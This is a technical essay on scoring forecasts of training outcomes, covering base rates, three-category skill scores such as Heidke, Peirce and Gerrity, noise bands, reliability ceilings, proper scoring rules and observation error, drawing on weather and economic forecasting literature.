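The labelling rule can make one label the most common. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) predict whether the US dollar will rise against the Canadian dollar. They label a rise 1 and everything else 0, and they fill gaps such as weekends, when the market is closed, with the last available rate. An hour without movement therefore gets the same label as a fall, which raises the score of a predictor that always chooses 0. They sensibly compare their models with always predicting the most common label and with persistence, which predicts that the last direction will repeat.

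On AlignmentForecastBench, where always answering "not emerged" is right about 78% of the time, Chen and colleagues include baselines that use each failure mode's history, such as predicting that it will emerge if it did in most of the training cases. They also test a majority vote among the 12 weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. This vote uses information about the dataset, so its score isn't a chance rate. But a forecaster that can't beat it is of little use to a developer who can afford to fine-tune a few small models. Their best forecaster did beat it.

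### Why each behaviour needs its own base rate

Pooling behaviours with different base rates can create the appearance of skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show this with an imaginary planet that has two small islands, one warm and one cold. The question is whether the day's high on each island will be above zero. The weather is completely unpredictable, so the best anyone can do is draw each forecast at random from the island's usual temperatures.

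Suppose the average high is one standard deviation above zero on the warm island and one below on the cold island. The high is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Random forecasts with those frequencies are right 73% of the time on each island. But an evaluator who pools the islands finds that highs above and below zero are equally common, takes 50% as the chance rate, and reports a skill of 0.47. If the evaluator calculates the chance rate separately for each island, it is 73% and the skill is zero.

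Hamill and Juras found this effect in three standard weather scores, and it grew as the islands' climates became more different. When the difference was large enough, almost any forecast looked nearly perfect, which also made it hard to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. They recommend analysing each climate separately and, if a single number is necessary, averaging the scores, weighted by the number of forecasts. In training forecasts, the behaviours correspond to the islands.

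To test a claim that a forecaster understands what a particular dataset will do, the evaluator should compare the forecaster with a baseline that uses the base rates for each behaviour. Knowing which behaviours tend to rise is useful to a developer with no records, but it doesn't require understanding the dataset. The evaluator should take the base rates from earlier outcomes where possible, since rates computed from the test set give the baseline information that no forecaster had. With only five or ten outcomes per behaviour, the rates will be rough, and grouping similar behaviours may be better.

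### The Heidke, Peirce and Gerrity scores

Weather forecasters have several scores for tables with three labels. The Heidke score takes the accuracy A and the chance rate M for guessing at the predictor's own call rates:

Heidke = (A − M)/(1 − M) = (0.635 − 0.463)/(1 − 0.463) = 0.32

This is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people who label the same items. A score of zero means the calls match the outcomes no more often than shuffled calls would.

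M depends on the predictor's own calls, so each predictor is measured against a different chance rate. Suppose a second predictor labels 34 of the rises, 70 of the no-change outcomes and 16 of the falls correctly, and makes 60 "up" calls, 95 "no change" calls and 45 "down" calls. Its accuracy is 60%, no better than "always no change". But its chance rate is 39.4%, so its Heidke score is 0.34, above the first predictor's 0.32. By this measure, the second predictor's calls contain slightly more information, even though fewer of them are right. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, says that random chance is usually not the best comparison, and suggests long-run averages or persistence instead.

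The multi-category Peirce score, also called the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant, has the same numerator. Its denominator uses the base rates of the outcomes and ignores the calls:

Peirce = (A − M)/(1 − B), where B = 0.25² + 0.60² + 0.15² = 0.445

For the three-way predictor this is 0.172/0.555, or 0.31. A perfect predictor makes each call as often as the label occurs, so its chance rate would be B. The denominator is how much that predictor would beat chance by. Every forecaster on the same set therefore has the same denominator, which makes comparisons a little easier.

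Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the three labels. The predictor finds 50% of the rises, 75% of the no-change outcomes and 40% of the falls, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. With this measure, the chance rate is one third. "Always no change" gets 100% on one label and 0% on the other two, and uniform or shuffled guesses also average 33.3%. The drawback is that each of the 30 falls has four times the weight of each of the 120 no-change outcomes, so a few lucky "down" calls can raise the score noticeably.

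None of these scores penalizes a reversal more than a near miss, so calling "down" when the outcome is "up" scores no worse than calling "no change". *Multicategorical Skill Scores*, a guide for users of the METplus verification software, criticizes the Heidke and Hanssen–Kuipers scores for this and recommends the Gerrity score for forecasts with more than two options.

The Gerrity score puts the labels in order (down, no change, up) and gives every combination of call and outcome a weight that depends on the base rates. For the invented set, the weights are:

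| | Outcome down | Outcome no change | Outcome up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "down" | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Called "no change" | −0.33 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| Called "up" | −1.00 | −0.41 | 1.59 |

Averaging the weights over the 200 calls gives a Gerrity score of 0.34. A simpler way to get the same number is to average the Peirce scores for two yes-or-no questions, "Will it fall?" and "Will it rise?" The Peirce score is the share of events that the forecaster called minus the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly called as events. The predictor called "down" for 12 of the 30 falls and 14 of the other 170 outcomes, which gives 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. It called "up" for 25 of the 50 rises and 20 of the other 150 outcomes, which gives 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. A reversal counts as a mistake on both questions, and a near miss on only one.

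The table also shows how strongly the Gerrity score favours rare labels, since a correct "down" scores twelve times as much as a correct "no change". This weighting suits an evaluator who wants to encourage forecasters to predict unusual changes, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few cases.

### How forecasters can play the scores

Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, call a score equitable if it gives random guesses and every constant answer the same bad result. Accuracy is not equitable, since "always no change" gets 60% and "always down" gets 15%. The Heidke, Peirce and Gerrity scores are equitable because random guesses and constant answers all average zero. Equitable scores are still vulnerable to the islands problem. On the invented set, the person who says "up" for sycophancy and "no change" for everything else has a pooled Heidke score of 0.41, higher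 than either predictor above.

An equitable score can also encourage forecasters to give an answer they think is probably wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has a 35% chance of being up, 55% of being no change and 10% of being down. The table shows how much each answer is worth under each score. (The numbers are comparable only within a row.)

| Score | Value of one call | "Up" | "No change" | "Down" |
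|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability | **0.35** | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | Probability ÷ base rate | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Peirce | Probability − base rate | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Heidke | Probability − 0.68 × base rate | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Gerrity | Average of the weights above | 0.23 | −0.04 | −0.23 |

(The 0.68 is one minus the predictor's Heidke score.) The best answer is "no change" under accuracy but "up" under each of the other four scores, even though the forecaster thinks "no change" is more likely.

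For yes-or-no forecasts, Wilson and Ebert list the probability above which saying "yes" raises the expected score. This threshold is 50% for accuracy, almost exactly the base rate for the Peirce score, and somewhere between the two for the Heidke score. For predicting whether an outcome in the invented set will be "up", the thresholds are 50%, 25% and about 34%. The Gerrity score has the same low thresholds as the yes-or-no Peirce scores it averages, so a "down" call has a higher expected score than "no change" once the probability of a fall exceeds 15%. Someone who follows that rule will make many "down" calls that are wrong five times out of six.

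Accuracy has the opposite effect. If no recipe has more than a 50% chance of moving, always predicting "no change" maximises accuracy, and a forecaster who can tell a 5% chance from a 45% chance scores no higher for it.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on the instructions. A forecaster who knows the scoring rule and picks the call with the highest expected score is doing what the evaluator asked for. But if some forecasters do this while others give the most likely label, the comparison between them depends partly on who read the rules. The evaluator should therefore announce the scoring rule before collecting forecasts and explain what it implies for borderline cases. Asking for probabilities, which the next section covers, avoids the problem.

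### Why one number is not enough

A developer who uses the three-way predictor may care about several things that a single score combines:

| Question | Predictor | Guessing at the same call rates |
|---|---|---|
| When it called a direction and the outcome moved, was the direction right? | 37 of 41 (90%) | 53% |
| When it called a direction, was the call right? | 37 of 71 (52%) | 21% |
| When the outcome moved, did it call the right direction? | 37 of 80 (46%) | 19% |

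The 90% figure is correct, but it leaves out the 30 directional calls on outcomes that didn't change and the 39 moves predicted as "no change". A developer who runs an experiment every time the predictor's call is "up" or "down" will see the predicted change only about half the time. Someone who relies on the predictor to catch harmful datasets will miss more than half of the moves.

The 52%, by contrast, is well above chance, even though it looks like a coin flip. Shuffled calls would be right only 21% of the time, because most outcomes don't move at all.

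The 90% is also not comparable with a score for two-way calls. The two-way predictor in the previous section got the direction right for 55 of the 80 moves, or 69%, but it had to choose a direction every time. If the three-way predictor had to do the same, and tossed a coin for each of the 39 moves it called "no change", it would get about 56 or 57 of the 80 right, or 71%. So the two may be about equally good at predicting direction, with most of the gap between 69% and 90% coming from the option to say "no change" in hard cases. Knowing when to commit makes a forecaster more useful, but readers can see that skill only if the evaluator publishes the whole three-by-three table.

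### How the band changes the chance rate

The width of the noise band affects the chance rate as much as the recipes do. Suppose the true changes in a set of experiments follow a bell curve around zero, and their standard deviation equals the standard error of an observed change. The observed changes therefore have a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. "Always no change" then scores:

| Edge of the band | "Always no change" | Moves among 200 outcomes |
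|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 52% | 96 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 83% | 33 |
| 3 standard errors | 97% | 7 |

A forecaster with 80% accuracy would be 28 points above this predictor with the narrowest band, 3 points below it with the middle one, and 17 points below it with the widest. Uniform guessing scores one third with any band, so an evaluator who compares forecasters only with uniform guessing could make nearly anyone look good by widening the band.

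The chance rate also depends on the recipes, so it can differ widely between benchmarks with the same labelling rules. If changes within 1.96 standard errors count as "no change", always predicting "no change" scores 95% when no recipe has any effect, and 62% when the true changes are spread twice as widely as the noise.

Equitable scores are zero for a constant answer however wide the band is, but they become unstable when moves are rare. With the widest band, only three or four of the 200 outcomes would be falls. Changing the call on one fall from "no change" to "down" would raise balanced accuracy by about 10 points and the Gerrity score by about 0.15.

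### Three categories in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have had to deal with a middle category for a long time. According to van den Dool (2012), in *Notes About CPC Seasonal Prediction*, the US National Weather Service has promoted forecasts of "below", "near normal" and "above" since at least 1940. Its Climate Prediction Center defines the three classes so that each has a one-in-three chance in the historical record. (For seasonal forecasts it previously used a 30/40/30 split, with which always saying "near normal" would be right 40% of the time.)

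Equal classes make one third the chance rate by design, and the Center builds that figure into its version of the Heidke score. The Climate Prediction Center's *CAS Skill Score Definition* gives the formula, where H is the number of correct forecasts and T the total:

score = 100 × (H − T/3)/(T − T/3)

The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* describes a score that is 0 for chance, 100 for a perfect forecast and −50 at worst. It differs from the Heidke score above, which calculates chance from the forecaster's own call rates. On the invented set, where the labels are far from equally common, the Center's formula would give the three-way predictor 45 and the general one 32. The Canadian Meteorological Centre lists two Heidke scores for the same three-by-three table, each with its own chance term. An evaluator who reports a Heidke score should therefore say which chance rate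 it uses.

The Center's forecasters mark an area "equal chances" when they see no reason to favour any category. This differs from "near normal", which is a prediction. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, an article on the US government's climate site, describes two ways the Center scores these areas. One counts each area as a third of a hit, and the other leaves them out. For US seasonal temperature forecasts since 1995, the average score was about 12 with the first method and 22 with the second. The first score equals the second multiplied by the share of the map where forecasters favoured a category, so neither score alone shows how much the forecasters knew.

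The two versions reward different behaviour. Suppose a forecaster covers 100 areas, has a 70% chance of being right in 10 of them, and a 40% chance in the other 90:

| Strategy | "Equal chances" areas dropped | One-third credit |
|---|---|---|
| Commit only in the 10 best areas | 55 | 5.5 |
| Commit everywhere | 14.5 | 14.5 |

A forecaster who wants a high score should be cautious in the first case and bold in the second. Livezey (2004), in *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, objected that forecasters could manipulate the Center's modified Heidke score in several ways, and that the score ignored how difficult a forecast was and how far off it was. Livezey wanted the Center to adopt the Gerrity score. The argument for keeping Heidke was that partners and customers were used to it, but Livezey replied that the customers generally didn't understand it. The Center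 still used the Heidke score in *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, which covers forecasts up to 2014.

The same issue arises if forecasters of training results may answer "don't know". Dropping those cases would reward anyone who answers only the easy ones. One-third credit works for the Center because its chance rate is one third, but forecasters would have no reason to accept it on the invented set, where "no change" is right 60% of the time. The evaluator could instead score a "don't know" as if the forecaster had given the most common label for that behaviour. The forecaster would then get the same credit as a predictor with no skill, and would gain nothing by skipping a case where they know more than that predictor.

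Van den Dool and Zoltan Toth explained in 1991 why forecasts of "near normal" so often fail. As van den Dool summarises it, the signal is vanishingly small compared with the noise. Raising the probability of that category even from 33% to 40% takes very high skill.

Mason, Ferro and Landman (2020), in *Forecasts of "normal"*, derive the limits for forecasts and outcomes that follow bell curves. A high enough forecast can make "above normal" nearly certain. But the middle category has an edge on both sides, and noise can push the outcome over either one even when the forecast is exactly average. In their model, the probability of "normal" can't exceed 40% unless the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is above about 0.57. For any forecaster with some skill but not perfect skill, the middle category scores lower than the outer ones on every measure they tried.

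Forecasters often favour the middle category. In the seasonal forecasts of the African Regional Climate Outlook Forums, "normal" had the highest probability 70% to 80% of the time, and normal conditions occurred notably less often than the forecasts implied. Mason and colleagues suggest that forecasters want to avoid predicting one extreme and getting the other, and that inequitable scores may encourage this choice.

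In training forecasts, the middle category usually covers much more than a third of outcomes. Mason and colleagues also consider this case, with El Niño forecasts in which the neutral category has a base rate of about 50%. The middle category may then usually be the most likely, but its probability still can't reach 100%, and it rises above its base rate less often than the outer categories' probabilities rise above theirs.

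The invented predictor shows the same pattern. Its "no change" calls are right 70% of the time, only 10 points above the base rate. Its "up" calls are right 56% of the time and its "down" calls 46%, each about 31 points above its base rate. The evidence that it has skill in predicting the recipes' effects is therefore mainly in its directional calls, even though "no change" would look like its best call to an evaluator who compared only the percentages correct.

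### A band around the forecast

Economists also use bands when they score directional forecasts, but not always around zero. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, examine three organisations' two-way forecasts of Thailand's economic growth and inflation for 2001 to 2021. The Bank of Thailand correctly predicted whether growth would rise or fall in 18 of 21 years, and the other two did so in 15 of 21 and 14 of 19.

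Sitthiyot and Holasut then counted a forecast as correct only if the direction was right and actual growth fell within a band of ±0.5 percentage points around the forecast. The Bank of Thailand's correct forecasts fell from 18 to 7, and the other two organisations' fell to 6 and 5. Sitthiyot and Holasut conclude that with this band, the three organisations' skill in forecasting direction is at best little better than random.

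That conclusion is too harsh, because the band tests size as well as direction. If the Bank predicts that growth will rise to 4% and it rises to 6%, the forecast counts as wrong even though the direction is right. A random forecaster would also have to get both right, which would happen much less than half the time, so the old chance rate no longer applies.

Unlike a band around the forecast, a noise band surrounds zero change and affects how the outcome is labelled. Year-to-year changes in growth had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If those changes follow a bell curve, a noise band of ±0.5 points would label only about 2 of the 21 years "no change", and most of the Bank's 18 correct calls would stand. A wider band around the forecast makes scoring more lenient, though at one standard deviation the three organisations' results for growth were the same as with no band. A wider noise band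 makes scoring stricter for two-way calls, because it turns more outcomes into "no change", which no two-way call can match.

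## Scoring when the true direction is uncertain

Even a forecaster who knew the true change for every recipe would have some predictions marked wrong, because the evaluator sees only the observed changes, and noise can flip their direction. The best achievable score can therefore be surprisingly low when the data are noisy.

Suppose the true changes in a set of experiments follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. The noise in each observed change follows another bell curve, whose standard deviation is the standard error SE. The evaluator uses no noise band and marks each two-way call against the sign of the observed change. The best possible call is then the sign of the true change, and it is right with probability

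ceiling = 1/2 + arctan(τ/SE)/π

The formula can be derived by writing the true change as τu and the noise as SE × v, where u and v are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Each experiment is then a point with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. The points are equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the probability of landing in any wedge from the centre is proportional to its angle. Experiments with a true rise fill the right-hand half, an angle of π. Among them, the observed change is also a rise when v is greater than −(τ/SE) × u, which holds for every direction above an angle of −arctan(τ/SE). Those directions cover an angle of π/2 + arctan(τ/SE), and dividing by π gives the formula. True falls give the same answer by symmetry.

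The ceiling is 65% when τ is half of SE, 75% when they are equal and 85% when τ is twice SE. A score of 70% therefore amounts to a skill of 0.57 where the ceiling is 85% and 0.8 where it is 75%. Where the ceiling is 65%, a score of 70% suggests luck, leaked results or a wrong estimate of the noise.

More training runs raise the ceiling. With a seed standard deviation of 2 points and true changes that also have a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 70% for one run against one, 78% for three against three and 87% for ten against ten. A good forecaster's score would rise along with it, with no improvement in the forecasts. (If the recipes tend to push the score one way, the ceiling is higher, but so is the score of someone who always names that direction.)

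When the evaluator uses a noise band, the skill formula for two-way calls needs a small correction. Let a be the forecaster's accuracy on the outcomes that moved, and let a* be the accuracy that someone who knew every true change would have on the same outcomes. Skill is then (a − ½)/(a* − ½), whether no-change outcomes are dropped or scored as wrong, half right or right. If a* were 96%, the two-way predictor on the invented set of 200 outcomes would have a skill of 0.41 instead of 0.375.

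For three-way calls, a band can leave almost no room for skill to improve accuracy. In the last section's example, where τ equals SE, always predicting "no change" scores 52% with a band of ±1 standard error and 83% with a band of ±1.96 standard errors. A forecaster who knew the true changes would score only 64% and 85%, so nobody could expect to reach that example's 80% with the narrower band. With the wider band, accuracy alone hardly distinguishes an expert from someone who always predicts "no change".

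### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

Nobody knows τ in advance, but repeated measurements can reveal it. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, study numbers computed from trained models and define their reliability as the share of the variation between units that comes from real differences. For training forecasts, the units are recipes and

reliability = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

The ceiling for two-way calls, in terms of reliability, is 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

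An evaluator can estimate reliability by splitting the runs in half. Suppose there are four baseline runs and four runs of each changed recipe. Two baseline runs and two runs of a changed recipe give one observed change for that recipe, and the remaining four runs give another. If the two sets of changes have a correlation r across recipes, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full four-run comparison as 2r/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 80%.

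When r = 0.5, the two halves agree on the direction only 67% of the time, because both are noisy and each has half the runs. A forecaster can therefore agree with the full result more often than the halves agree with each other, so the halves' agreement rate is not a substitute for these steps.

A shared baseline causes the opposite error, making the estimated ceiling too high. An error in the baseline average can reverse the sign of many small changes, but it doesn't affect the correlation between the halves. Li and Ni make the general point that no correction for reliability removes a disturbance that affects every unit.

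### When correcting for noise fails

Noise also shrinks correlations. If two quantities have a true correlation r and reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the expected correlation between their measured values is roughly r × √(ρ₁ρ₂). A forecast is a fixed number with a reliability of 1, so if the observed changes have a reliability of 0.5, someone who predicts every true change exactly will have a correlation of about 0.71 with the observed changes. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed correcting for this by dividing the measured correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂).

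Spearman's correction can fail because the evaluator has to estimate the reliabilities. Li and Ni applied it to two scores for how hard an image is to learn, one based on the model's error early in training and the other on how much its confidence fluctuates. They calculated the corrected correlation separately for each of the 100 classes in the image dataset CIFAR-100, using about 500 images per class and two training seeds. In 70 classes, it fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest value was about 24,000.

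Such results appear when an estimated reliability is just above zero. With 50 recipes, three measurements of each and a true reliability of 0.2 for their average, the estimate will be zero or negative about one time in five, and fairly often it will be positive but too small to use safely. Li and Ni prove that the correction's average squared error is infinite, even if the evaluator uses separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities. Cutting off the results at ±1 makes the error finite but sets many estimates to exactly -1 or 1. In a simulation with those 50 recipes and a true correlation of 0.4, the cut-off correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, against 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

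Their own rule first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either fails, the rule returns the uncorrected correlation, labeled as such. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller and keeps it bounded. In the 50-unit simulation, the rule made no correction in 87% of runs and was no more accurate than the raw correlation. With 500 units, it made no correction in 12% of runs and cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule can correct too little when the true correlation is large. With a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 units, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that used resampling to set a minimum for the reliabilities.

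Most sets of training forecasts contain closer to 50 recipes than 500, so their evaluators should usually report the uncorrected correlation next to the estimated reliability. Skill requires the same caution because its formula divides by the ceiling minus the chance rate. If the estimated reliability is 0.01, the estimated ceiling is 53%, and a two-way score of 56% becomes a skill of 1.9.

### Probabilities instead of labels

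Suppose three runs of a changed recipe average 2 points higher than three baseline runs, with a standard error of 1.63 points. The difference falls within the earlier 95% noise band of ±4.5 points, so the label is "no change", but the evaluator can also estimate how likely a real effect is.

Suppose a true change counts as "up" if it is above +1 point and "down" if it is below −1. If every size of true change was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), the true change now follows a bell curve centered on +2 with a standard deviation of 1.63. The soft label consists of the probabilities that the true change is above +1 (0.73), between −1 and +1 (0.24), and below −1 (0.03).

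A flat prior is rarely realistic, because it treats a rise of 50 points as no less likely than a rise of half a point. If the evaluator knows that true changes follow a bell curve around zero, the best estimate of this one is the observed change times the reliability. That pulls the estimate towards zero and changes the soft label:

| Prior for the true change | Best estimate | Down | No change | Up |
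|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Bell curve, τ = 1.63 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Bell curve, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The same measurement makes "up" the most likely label with a flat prior and "no change" the most likely with the narrowest one. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how to choose the prior and estimate τ from other outcomes, perhaps separately for each behaviour. The prior must not depend on the forecasts, because forecasters would then partly determine the labels used to score them.

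### Scoring probability forecasts

Forecasters can also give each label a probability, such as 0.1 for "down", 0.3 for "no change" and 0.6 for "up". University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that when there are more than two labels, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all of them. If the outcome is "up", the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26 (lower is better).

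The ranked probability score sums the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. The forecast gives 0.1 to "down" and 0.4 to "down or no change". If the outcome is "up", neither of these happened, so the score is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. If it is "no change", only the second happened, so the score is 0.1² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.37.

| Outcome | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.26 | 0.17 |
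| No change | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Down | 1.26 | 1.17 |

*Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) divides the ranked probability score, which it traces to Epstein in 1969, by the number of labels minus one. With three labels, this halves every score, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same convention.

To score the forecast against the soft label from the flat prior, the evaluator averages the forecast's scores over the possible outcomes, which gives 0.73 × 0.17 + 0.24 × 0.37 + 0.03 × 1.17, or about 0.25. Even a forecast that matched the soft label exactly would score 0.23, so only 0.02 is due to the forecast. The rest reflects uncertainty about what happened.

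For probability forecasts, the equivalent of the chance rate is the score from giving the base rates every time (15% down, 60% no change, 25% up). On the hard labels of the invented set, this gives an average ranked probability score of 0.315. A forecaster has to score below that to show any skill, and using base rates for each behaviour would set a stricter standard.

Both scores are strictly proper. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) defines a score as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. A proper score is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. For a yes-or-no question with true probability p and forecast q, the expected score under the single-error version of the Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only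 when q = p.

Asking for probabilities and grading them with a strictly proper score solves the problem in the last section, where a forecaster who thought "up" had a 35% chance and "no change" 55% could gain by answering "up". That forecaster now does best by reporting exactly those probabilities. However, Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, for a wide class of measures, no score for yes-or-no events can be both proper and equitable. An evaluator who moves to probabilities must therefore give up the guarantee that all constant forecasts score the same, and compare forecasts with base rates explicitly.

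### Should near misses earn credit?

The Brier score does not depend on the order of the labels. If the outcome is "up", a forecaster gets the same score whether they put 0.3 on "no change" and 0.1 on "down" or the reverse. The ranked probability score is 0.17 for the first forecast and 0.25 for the second.

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example of a wind farm whose output can fall into any of five ranges. Three forecasters each put 0.6 on the middle range, where the output falls. One spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the four remaining ranges, one splits it between the two neighbouring ranges, and one splits it between the two extremes. A quadratic score, equivalent to the Brier score but with higher values better, gives them 0.80, 0.76 and 0.76, so the first forecaster ranks highest and the other two tie. Their ranked probability scores, where lower is better, are 0.10,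 0.08 and 0.16, so the forecaster who chose the neighbouring ranges ranks highest.

Football forecasters have argued over whether a score should give credit for probability placed near the actual outcome. Constantinou and Fenton held in 2012 that when the home team wins, probability placed on a draw should earn more than probability placed on an away win, so they recommended the ranked probability score. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) disputes that nearness should count. It also considers the ignorance score, a logarithmic score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. A local score may appeal because, once the home team has won, it can seem irrelevant how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and an away win.

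The case for giving credit for near misses is stronger for training results than for football. The three labels are ranges of one number, so a little noise can turn "up" into "no change" but will rarely turn it into "down". A reversal also does more harm than a near miss to a developer who acts on the forecast. However, soft labels already account for the noise. Scored against the soft label above, the two forecasts that tied under the Brier score get about 0.44 and 0.52, because the soft label gives more weight to "no change" than to "down". With soft labels, the remaining reason to use the ranked probability score is that reversals do more harm. The ignorance score works poorly with soft labels, because a forecast that gives a label zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if the soft label gives it any weight.

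The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher, even among strictly proper scores. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares a forecast distribution that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. The ignorance score ranks the wide one higher, while for a factor of 2 the continuous ranked probability score ranks the narrow one higher.

### When the outcome itself may be wrong

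Weather forecasters also have to score forecasts against faulty measurements. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that against such measurements, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Suppose the observed direction of a change is wrong 25% of the time. A forecaster who knows that the true change is a rise, and says so with 100% confidence, has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (with the single-error version). Saying 75% would improve the score to 0.19, because a rise will be observed 75% of the time.

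That suits a forecast of the next run, but for a forecast of the true change the evaluator needs a correction. Ferro's is a modified score that, averaged over the noise, equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. For a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability e, an observed "up" receives

((1 − e) × score if up − e × score if down)/(1 − 2e)

and an observed "down" receives the same expression with the two scores swapped. Take someone who says 90% for a rise, which would score 0.01 if the truth is up and 0.81 if it is down. With e = 0.25, the corrected scores are −0.39 for an observed rise and 1.21 for an observed fall. If the truth is up, their average is 0.75 × (−0.39) + 0.25 × 1.21 = 0.01, as it should be. The individual scores vary a lot, though, and can even be negative.

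*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) proposed a steadier correction, the soft-label average. It averages the ordinary score over the possible true directions, weighted by their probabilities given the observation. If rises and falls are equally common, someone who always gives a rise a 90% chance gets 0.21 for an observed rise and 0.61 for an observed fall. The average is 0.41, the same as with Ferro's correction, and the spread is a quarter as large. Naveau and Bessac prove that the two corrections always have the same average score and that theirs never has the larger variance. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) tested the method on simulated forecasts with 1,000 observations each. It detected faulty forecasts about as well as scoring against the truth would, while tests using the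 ordinary score often rejected perfect forecasts.

But their proof treats the forecast as fixed while the truth varies. A skilled forecaster's answer depends on the truth, and soft labels can then be badly unfair. The table gives expected Brier scores when rises and falls are equally common and a quarter of the labels are wrong:

| Scored against | Always says 50% | Knows the true direction, says 0% or 100% |
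|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.25 | 0 |
| Observed labels | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Observed labels, with Ferro's correction | 0.25 | 0 |

With soft labels, a forecaster who always knows the true direction scores worse than one who has no information about it. The soft label gives the true direction a probability of 75% when the measurement is right and only 25% when it is wrong. The evaluator's prior doesn't include what the forecaster knows, so justified confidence is scored as overconfidence.

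Ferro's correction has no such bias as long as the noise is independent of the forecasts, but it increases the variance of the scores. With 80 outcomes, the knowledgeable forecaster's average corrected score would have a standard error of about 0.10, which is small enough to detect a lead of 0.25 but not one much smaller. The evaluator also has to know how often labels are wrong. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* describes how to estimate this rate for reports of tornadoes and aircraft icing from gold-standard observations. An evaluator of training forecasts could do something similar by rerunning a few recipes with many seeds and counting how often a single run gets the direction wrong.

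A third method leaves the score alone and adds observation noise to the forecast before scoring it. Ben Bouallegue (2018), in *On the impact of observation uncertainty on ensemble verification results*, follows earlier work in using this method, and argues that the quality of observations should not affect the ranking of forecasting systems. If a forecaster is certain of a true rise of 2 points and the standard error is 1.63, the evaluator would score the forecast as an 89% probability of an observed rise. This requires no prior and doesn't penalise the forecaster for being certain. However, according to workshop slides from the European weather centre (ECMWF, 2007), adding noise attributes measurement error to the forecast, and for categories it isn't equivalent to removing the noise from the observations.

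*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that a proper score can still rank forecasts wrongly if their observations are not equally noisy. For example, someone tested on recipes with five seeds each has an advantage over someone tested on single runs. Ferro's correction removes this advantage on average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the correction when scoring AI weather models because two sets of observations disagree. The paper scores forecasts against each set in turn while treating the other as the truth.

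For training forecasts, adding noise to the forecast is the simplest choice if forecasters can predict the size of the true change and state how sure they are. If they give only the probability of a direction, Ferro's correction is better. Soft labels describe an experiment's result well, but they are safe for scoring only when most are close to 0 or 1.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

The WMT contest's measure for whole translation systems, soft pairwise accuracy, also deals with uncertain outcomes. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced it. For two systems, they compute a one-sided p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. To get each p-value, they swap the two systems' scores at random, sentence by sentence, 1,000 times, and count how often the resulting difference is at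 least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that the second is, and 0.5 means that nobody can tell. The metric's credit for the pair is

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and its final score is the average over all pairs. If the human ratings are practically tied, a metric gets full credit only by being equally undecided. If it picks a winner with confidence, it gets about half credit, whichever winner it picks.

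Ordinary pairwise accuracy rounds every p-value to 0 or 1, and Thompson and colleagues argue that this adds noise. In the 2022 English–German data, the ordinary version gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while the soft version gave each metric a different score. The soft version also found 163 significant differences between metrics instead of 108, and across six datasets it found 31% more on average. These results show that the soft version is more stable and makes finer distinctions, but they don't show that it is more correct, because nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics.

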